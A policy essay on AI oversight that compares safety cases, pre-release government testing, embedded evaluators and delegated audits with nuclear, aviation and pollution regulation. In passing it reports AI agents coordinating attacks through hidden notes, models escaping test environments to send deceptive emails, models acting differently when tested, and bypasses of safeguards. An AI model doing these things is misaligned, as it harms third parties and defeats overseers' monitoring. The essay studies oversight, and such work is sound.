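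Nuclear engineers worry about common causes, meaning single events that disable several safeguards at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency generators, so having several of them gave little protection. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells inspectors to look for such effects where relevant, including between neighbouring facilities.

Two of a developer's safeguards may have been trained on the same examples, or one team may have designed both and overlooked the same danger each time. Two monitors that both read a model's written reasoning would fail together if the model left its plan out of that reasoning. This is realistic, since OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misconduct than its predecessor's did.

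A developer can measure part of the problem by sending the same attacks through both safeguards and counting how often both fail, though the count covers only attacks that the testers thought of. In 10,000 attempts with the rates above, it would expect one joint failure if the safeguards were independent and about 11 with the common cause. A regulator should ask for this joint count, because it can't work out how often the safeguards fail together from two separate success rates of 99 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the joint rate is below 0.01 per cent, a developer would need roughly 30,000 attempts without a joint failure.

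### The Nimrod crash and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had a recent safety case, an argument that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the crash and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The ministry had left the safety case to the manufacturer, BAE Systems, at a cost of several hundred thousand pounds. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that none of the staff at the Nimrods' base had contributed to the safety case and few knew it existed. The company handed it over in a PowerPoint session.

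The safety case showed signs of being unfinished. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. People treated the safety case as a formality because they assumed that a type of aircraft with 30 years of successful flights must be safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model that has been on sale for several months without a known disaster.

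Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they had sometimes never seen, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They described the aircraft as designed, ignoring age and wear. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure but not whether the conclusions were true. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. One witness in that investigation said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

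Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep them short and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, but rejected the new name, as MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records.

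The problem persists. In June 2026 the ONR replaced two of its guides with a simpler one because it wanted operators to use safety cases in their daily work. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) contrasts this purpose with documents "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Nobody has shown that a compliance file would have saved the Nimrod, and a checklist could also have omitted the hot pipe.

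For AI, his advice means the engineers who train, monitor and secure a model should help write its safety case. A policy department or law firm might write a more polished document but would know less about how the safeguards fail. The engineers may be too optimistic about their own work, though, so someone else has to challenge the safety case. The law could require the developer to submit the strongest objections its internal reviewers raised, along with its answers. Reviewers might then word their objections more cautiously, but a file with no objections would at least make a regulator suspicious.

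### What AI developers file now

System cards contain much of the evidence for a safety case but often don't connect it to a precise claim. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a safety case because they argue for a conclusion. Both began as voluntary publications, and developers still choose most of what goes into them.

California made part of this practice compulsory in January 2026. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and state how far outside evaluators took part, by the time it releases a new frontier model. It may do this in a system card, and it can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years. A developer that makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue,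 but a public finding that it lied about safety could cost it far more.

The closest thing to a regulatory safety case is the Safety and Security Model Report, which developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice give to the European Commission's AI Office. It describes the model, the risks the developer examined, the test results and the safeguards. The developer must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is particularly useful because officials then know what to watch for. A developer might write, for example, that its justification fails once outsiders can remove the safeguards in less than a day.

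The Code also requires developers to update their reports. OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need revision, and it must revise a report if further training or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But a developer can release a model at the same time as it submits the report, without waiting for the AI Office to accept it, so the public may start using the model before officials have finished reading.

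These documents cover released models better than training. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework sometimes covers models that only its staff use, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. In September 2026 the company proposed safety cases for training runs. These would fill a gap, since its models had twice reached outside systems during tests or training that summer.

A safety case for training can't rely on tests of the finished model, which doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to argue that the model cannot escape its training environment, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a similar argument in 2025 for a model that a company uses internally. In their sketch, the developer assumes that the model may try to cause harm. A team of testers acts as the hostile model, and the developer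 checks whether its monitors and restrictions work against them.

Developers can get some of the evidence from smaller models. During its August pause, OpenAI used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But a larger model may behave differently, so a case based on small runs should specify when staff will pause the large run and test again.

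### What a regulator could verify

OpenAI published a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent for Astra. Without the underlying records, a reader can't tell whether the requests were realistic, whether the graders counted correctly or whether staff ran a second test with a worse result. An official could recount the failures using the requests, the answers and the grading rules. A log of every test that staff started, including those they abandoned, would help the official find unpublished results.

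The EU Code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five examples are enough to show what sort of test it was, but not to check a score. If 8.5 per cent of answers were failures, there would be a 64 per cent chance (0.915<sup>5</sup>) that five random examples included no failures.

Some claims are easy to verify if the law requires the right records:

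- **Which model the staff tested.** The developer can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the model's file. If the fingerprints of the tested and released versions match, the files are the same. An inspector still has to confirm that the company's servers run that file with the filters described in the safety case.
- **When the staff chose the danger level.** The developer can send its test plan to the regulator before testing begins, so that it can't move the threshold after seeing the score.
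- **Whether two safeguards fail together.** The regulator can ask for the results of both safeguards on the same attacks and recalculate the joint rate.

Other claims are hard to settle with any document. A regulator can read how the testers tried to bring out a model's full ability, but it can't know whether they missed a better method or whether the model held back. To get closer to an answer, it has to test the model itself. Officials also can't rely on a description of network isolation, because an accurate account of the intended design would not have revealed the configuration error behind OpenAI's September incident. Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases that described aircraft "as designed", and much the same criticism applies here.

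Officials should also find out who wrote the safety case. In its new guide, the ONR expects nuclear operators to disclose where they used AI to draft text, construct arguments or carry out analysis. This is more serious for an AI developer, because the model under review may have written the tests, graded the answers and drafted the argument that it is safe. If the model was mistaken or deceptive, all three could be wrong for the same reason. A developer could reduce this risk by having people, or at least a different company's model, regrade a random sample of the answers.

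## Government testing before release and inspectors inside companies

A government can check what a developer has submitted by testing the model for a few weeks before release, or by placing an inspector inside the company to follow the work from the start. The United States and Britain mostly test models before release, with the developer's consent. China requires a test for public chatbots, but that test has little to do with hacking or pathogens.

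### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after months of argument inside his administration. An early draft would reportedly have made vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft was voluntary but gave the government 90 days of access to each model. LaCasse writes in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that Trump meant to sign this version on 21 May but dropped it after talking to David Sacks. The final order cut the period to 30 days.

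Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up the review, which has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of the classified cyber benchmark, whether a model is covered. The director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days.
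3. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

In the White House text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public may have to wait much longer. The delay is meant to let a bank or hospital use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers get a similar one.

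The NSA's role is awkward because it protects government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has its own reasons for wanting early access to a model that finds unknown flaws. The order calls for limits on how officials use the models they borrow, but leaves those officials to write the limits.

The closing clause of section 3 stops officials from citing that section as their authority for a compulsory licence or permit, but it doesn't ban licensing altogether. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

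### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States.

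The government's letter restricted only foreigners' use of the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company disabled both models worldwide to comply.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could write the same code. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily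 strong.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version of events, but outsiders have little to check it against because Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement also says that the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A voluntary test doesn't end in a decision that binds the rest of the government, so other officials could still act on a single report three days after the release.

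The legal basis was doubtful too. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence. He cited a statute on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now.

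The government's best argument is probably that a foreign company could train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover only the source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

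On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners that wanted to use Mythos, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "future models" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). It is hard to call these commitments voluntary, because the company made them while its best products were off the market.

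Anthropic did not object to a government having the power to stop a release. It wanted that power set out in statute, with a transparent process and technical grounds, and argued that the June order had neither.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy then raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). On 26 June, after receiving a request rather than an order, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies instead of the public.

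Accounts differ on who chose those companies. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved the companies, and Altman reportedly told staff that officials would consider customers case by case. If the reports are right, the government could veto who bought the product, though no law gave it that power.

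CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source told reporters that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But a week earlier Lutnick had boasted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

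| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Sent a binding letter on 12 June | Asked for a limited release |
| Legal basis | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | None cited |
| What the company had to do | Obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Nothing |
| What the company did | Disabled both models for all users | Released the model to about 20 companies |
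| How long the public waited | 19 days | 13 days |

The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 in June without disobeying any order. But doing so would have been bold, because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's models off the market with a single letter. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) had already predicted that taking part might be almost compulsory in practice. OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders.

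### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the permanent framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the White House briefed them on 4 August. The details were still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Public knowledge of the review comes from leaks. Nolan reports that officials from several agencies run it together and keep the borrowed models in high-security environments that log every access. Nobody outside the process knows which organisations qualify as trusted partners, or why. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have access and calls the list an industrial policy without accountability. A place on the list is worth money because it lets a company repair its software before its competitors can.

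Smaller developers, who were not included in the briefing, fear that the framework favours their largest competitors. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could also use the choice of partners against companies they dislike. He could point to Anthropic, which was suing the Defense Department for labelling it a supply chain risk.

In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). Another 27 organisations signed, including Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons. But it has little reason to withhold the rules on who may join, how long a review lasts or which official signs the result,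 because hackers would learn nothing useful from them.

### How CAISI and UK AISI test models

CAISI depends on agreements with developers. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may provide versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

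Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its abilities, and one with safeguards to measure how much work it takes to get past them.

UK AISI also relies on companies' consent. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed in principle to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the institute test models before release. The institute now tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, or act without supervision, and whether their safeguards are weak.

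In December 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of o1, an OpenAI model. The American team gave it 40 public hacking exercises. It solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best older model tested. The difference is four exercises, too few to show much about how the model would perform against a real company. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

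Their attacks on safeguards have produced clearer benefits. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could have taken control of the computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute probably found more of these because OpenAI had given it unprotected models and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors users' requests.

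Neither institute publishes a standard timetable. Officials had GPT-5.6 for about a month before its limited release, and further testing took almost two more weeks. The institutes first send their findings to the developer, which can fix a problem before release and may describe the results in a system card. UK AISI also publishes some reports. CAISI has done so too, but De Mooy cites reports that, within days of the June order, the administration told it to stop. If that is still the policy, Americans can learn what CAISI found only from the developer.

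Open-weight models are an exception to this dependence. In 2025 CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them without asking the company's permission. When CAISI used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. But such a test can begin only after the model has been released to the public.

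### What a few weeks of testing can miss

A tester can show that a model is dangerous by making it do something dangerous. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because someone else may be more skilful or patient. Suppose 20 testers spend eight hours a day for 30 days trying to get past a model's safeguards, a total of 4,800 hours. If the model then reaches 100 million people and one in 10,000 spends an hour on the same task, the public will spend 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic and its outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable before launch, and three days after launch officials were acting on a report of a bypass.

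The model may also change after the test. If the developer fixes a flaw, adds a tool or relaxes an overcautious filter, the released model will differ slightly from the one the government tested. This is presumably why American officials asked for models close to their final form.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good conduct in an evaluation doesn't guarantee good conduct in use.

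Government tests can also go wrong. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. Nolan reports that they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute has said it doesn't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets, and it is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring. A state review body would need the same protections it demands of developers, ideally before its first test.

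### China's compulsory test

A company preparing the security assessment for a public chatbot in China must follow a published standard. A standards committee issued the detailed requirements in 2024 as TC260-003, and a national standard based on them, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others deal with commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, such as privacy. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It then draws a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate test uses at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent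 of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

The company sends its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there also test the model with their own questions before the national office decides. The process can take months. An employee of one Chinese developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed at first without learning exactly why. The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and has added more since. Companies that build a product on another company's filed model usually go through a simpler registration.

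These numbers weaken the claim that compulsory testing before release must halt an AI industry. But China has shown this only for a test of what a chatbot says. The 2024 document urges companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malicious software and biological weapons, but sets no test for any of them. The pass mark, which allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, may be tolerable for rude remarks but would be far too lenient for dangers such as instructions on growing a pathogen.

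The standard has two features that the American framework lacks: companies can read it before they build a product and know what score they need, and officials can still ask questions that the company hasn't seen.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to station inspectors permanently at reactors in the late 1970s, and it extended the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its long-standing practice is to have at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, which means over 100 inspectors across more than 50 plants.

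The inspectors are federal employees. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. Federal regulations require the operator to give them an office and the same immediate access to the plant that its regular employees have. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

On an ordinary day, an inspector might visit the control room, attend the morning planning meeting, read the overnight reports of faulty equipment and watch a repair. Inspectors don't run the plant and rarely have to issue commands. When they ask awkward questions, the operator knows that they report to an NRC regional office, which can send specialists, and that the commission can order a shutdown.

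Researchers can't easily measure what the programme achieves, because every American plant has resident inspectors, which leaves no comparison group. Individual cases give mixed evidence. In 2010 NRC inspectors found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was poorly protected against a severe flood. The operator disputed the finding but improved its defences, and in June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant. Nobody can prove that the old defences would have failed, and the case supports on-site inspection in general more than it supports resident inspectors.

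The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is the main counterexample. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining about a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, concluded in 2004 that NRC staff had seen signs of the problem without recognising how serious they were. The inspectors had all the access they needed but had not connected the rust and acid deposits with a hole in the vessel.

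### Embedded evaluators at AI developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with continuing access. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. The SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal law, also provides for embedded evaluators and would give the government power to block releases. These evaluators would do a different job from the technical staff Anthropic promised in June to lend to government testers. Those employees can help officials use a model properly, but they can't be counted on to expose their employer's mistakes.

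The attack on Hugging Face shows what an embedded evaluator might add. Nolan summarises a talk in which OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. They broke into Hugging Face in July. An evaluator who could read the repository would have had about two months to notice, whereas a government tester with access to the finished model for 30 days would never have seen it.

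But OpenAI's own engineers had access to the repository too. An evaluator would have needed the time to search it and the experience to see why the notes were alarming. Otherwise the evaluator would have missed the problem, as inspectors did at Davis-Besse. Two people at each developer might be enough for a nuclear-style programme if they had good software for searching logs, but probably not if they had to check hundreds of training runs by hand.

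The companies' pledges are useful because they can take effect before Congress acts, and they let both sides find out what access is practical. But they are much weaker than the arrangement at a nuclear plant. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can narrow their access or ask them to leave, and it has the most reason to do so just after they find something embarrassing. Federal regulations give the NRC's inspectors their access rights, and the plant's operator can't choose more lenient inspectors.

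A law on embedded evaluators could copy several of the nuclear rules almost word for word. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's safety staff, including to unreleased models, monitoring logs and abandoned tests. They could inspect without notice and report their findings to the government without the company's permission. Limiting their postings would also make sense, but the limit should be shorter than seven years, because in that time people at a fast-growing company could become an evaluator's friends or future employers.

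Developers fairly object that giving an outsider access to a model's parameters gives spies another person to bribe or hack. But evaluators rarely need to copy the parameters. They could run tests and read records on the company's own computers, with a log of everything they open. The company could check the log for theft but not use it to restrict legitimate inquiries.

The evaluators would also need an office to report to. A resident inspector who finds a faulty valve can tell the NRC, which can ask its inspectors at other plants to check the same type of valve. Private evaluators who have signed separate confidentiality agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic might not be allowed to share findings this way. Had they worked for a state review body, an evaluator who found agents leaving notes at OpenAI in May could have had colleagues looking for the same behaviour at Anthropic, Google and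 Meta that week.

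## Private auditors and certification delegated to companies

A government that can't hire enough inspectors can let the private sector do some of the reviewing. It may authorise a company's own engineers to check a product on the regulator's behalf (delegated certification), or it may require the company to hire an outside auditor. This helps because most specialists already work in industry, private firms can hire faster than ministries, and the company pays instead of the taxpayer. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told the Senate that his agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do the certification work it left to manufacturers.

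Reviewers who are employed or hired by the company under review depend on it for a promotion or next year's contract. They can weaken the review without lying, by running one fewer test or leaving a doubt out of the report.

Letting a company choose its auditor makes wrongful approval more likely, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If an official picks one at random, the model has a 10 per cent chance of approval. If the developer can try them one after another until one approves, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent.

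### How Boeing employees certify aircraft for the FAA

Jay Clayton, who now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has cited aviation as a model for AI policy. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The FAA's main duties included both until 1996, when Congress removed the promotion of aviation after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. But the agency continued to rely on manufacturers' employees for much of its work.

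A new airliner needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The process has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which regulations apply and what evidence will show that the design complies.
2. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and calculations. For delegated findings, other employees of the manufacturer act for the FAA and decide whether the evidence is good enough.
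4. The FAA issues the certificate.

For decades the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to its own specialists. A 2005 rule allowed it to authorise a whole company instead, which then chose the employees and managed their work. Boeing received this authorisation in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees were acting for the FAA, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 people.

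### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor to start, and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. The new version needed only one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

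The FAA delegated more of the certification as the project went on, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities, led by the former accident investigator Christopher Hart, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Boeing had spread the relevant information across several documents and not updated all of them after the redesign.

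Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and react within about four seconds. In 2020, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a 2012 simulator test and had described the result as catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

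On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing another 157. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the two.

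The House committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA might not have done better on its own. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't correct the problem. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under it. But delegation is supposed to give the regulator the knowledge of people inside the company, and in this case the delegates, whose pay and careers depended on Boeing, knew about the ten-second test while the FAA didn't.

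### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each engineer a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and it assigns advisers whom these engineers can contact without going through their managers. Managers who interfere with the engineers risk a fine. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

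The law also set up a panel of outside experts, who reported in February 2024. They found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising its delegates. But managers could still retaliate against delegates through salaries and furlough rankings.

The FAA can also take back work it has delegated, which a regulator can do only if it keeps some inspectors of its own. From November 2019 only FAA inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks so that inspectors could compare the results.

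An AI law could similarly authorise safety engineers at OpenAI or Google to make findings for the state. They know the models best, and the 2020 rules on approval, interference and direct contact would suit them quite well. The limit on delegating critical features would have a much larger effect than in aviation, because no frontier model has been in service for decades. Company engineers could confirm that the tested model file matches the released one, but the government would have to examine for itself whether the model can carry out a serious cyberattack, as the FAA now must with comparable questions about aircraft.

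### The audit experiment in Gujarat

An outside auditor doesn't rely on the company for promotion, but may still rely on it for future work. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

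Their sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one for comparison. The experiment lasted two years and changed several things at once for the selected plants:

- **Choice.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. It was high enough to cover a proper audit, which many factories had not been paying for.
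- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent technical institutions returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspiciously large number of auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

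Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful in the new one, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

Pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

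The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how well any one change would work alone. Its auditors could also measure what mattered directly. Honest auditors using a probe in the same chimney will get nearly the same reading, but no instrument measures the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. A second team could still repeat a hacking test, recount the failures or check whether a monitor was switched on. The Gujarat method would therefore suit the factual parts of a developer's safety case better than the final judgement on whether the risk is acceptable.

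The AI laws that American states passed in 2026 leave both the choice of auditor and the payment to the developer.

### Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will require every large developer to hire an outside organisation to audit it once a year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

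Auditors will have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. However, the company may make them read the documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for a model's parameters, but if the company applies them to an ordinary meeting record, an auditor could find it hard to prove later what the record contained.

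The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer with a lax framework can therefore get a good report by following it. The most useful part of the audit may be the assessment of internal controls, in which auditors have to examine whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. An auditor at OpenAI, for example, could ask how often the chief executive overrules the Safety Advisory Group.

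Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law does not license auditors or require anyone to repeat their work. State officials can see whether an audit exists but will find it hard to judge its quality.

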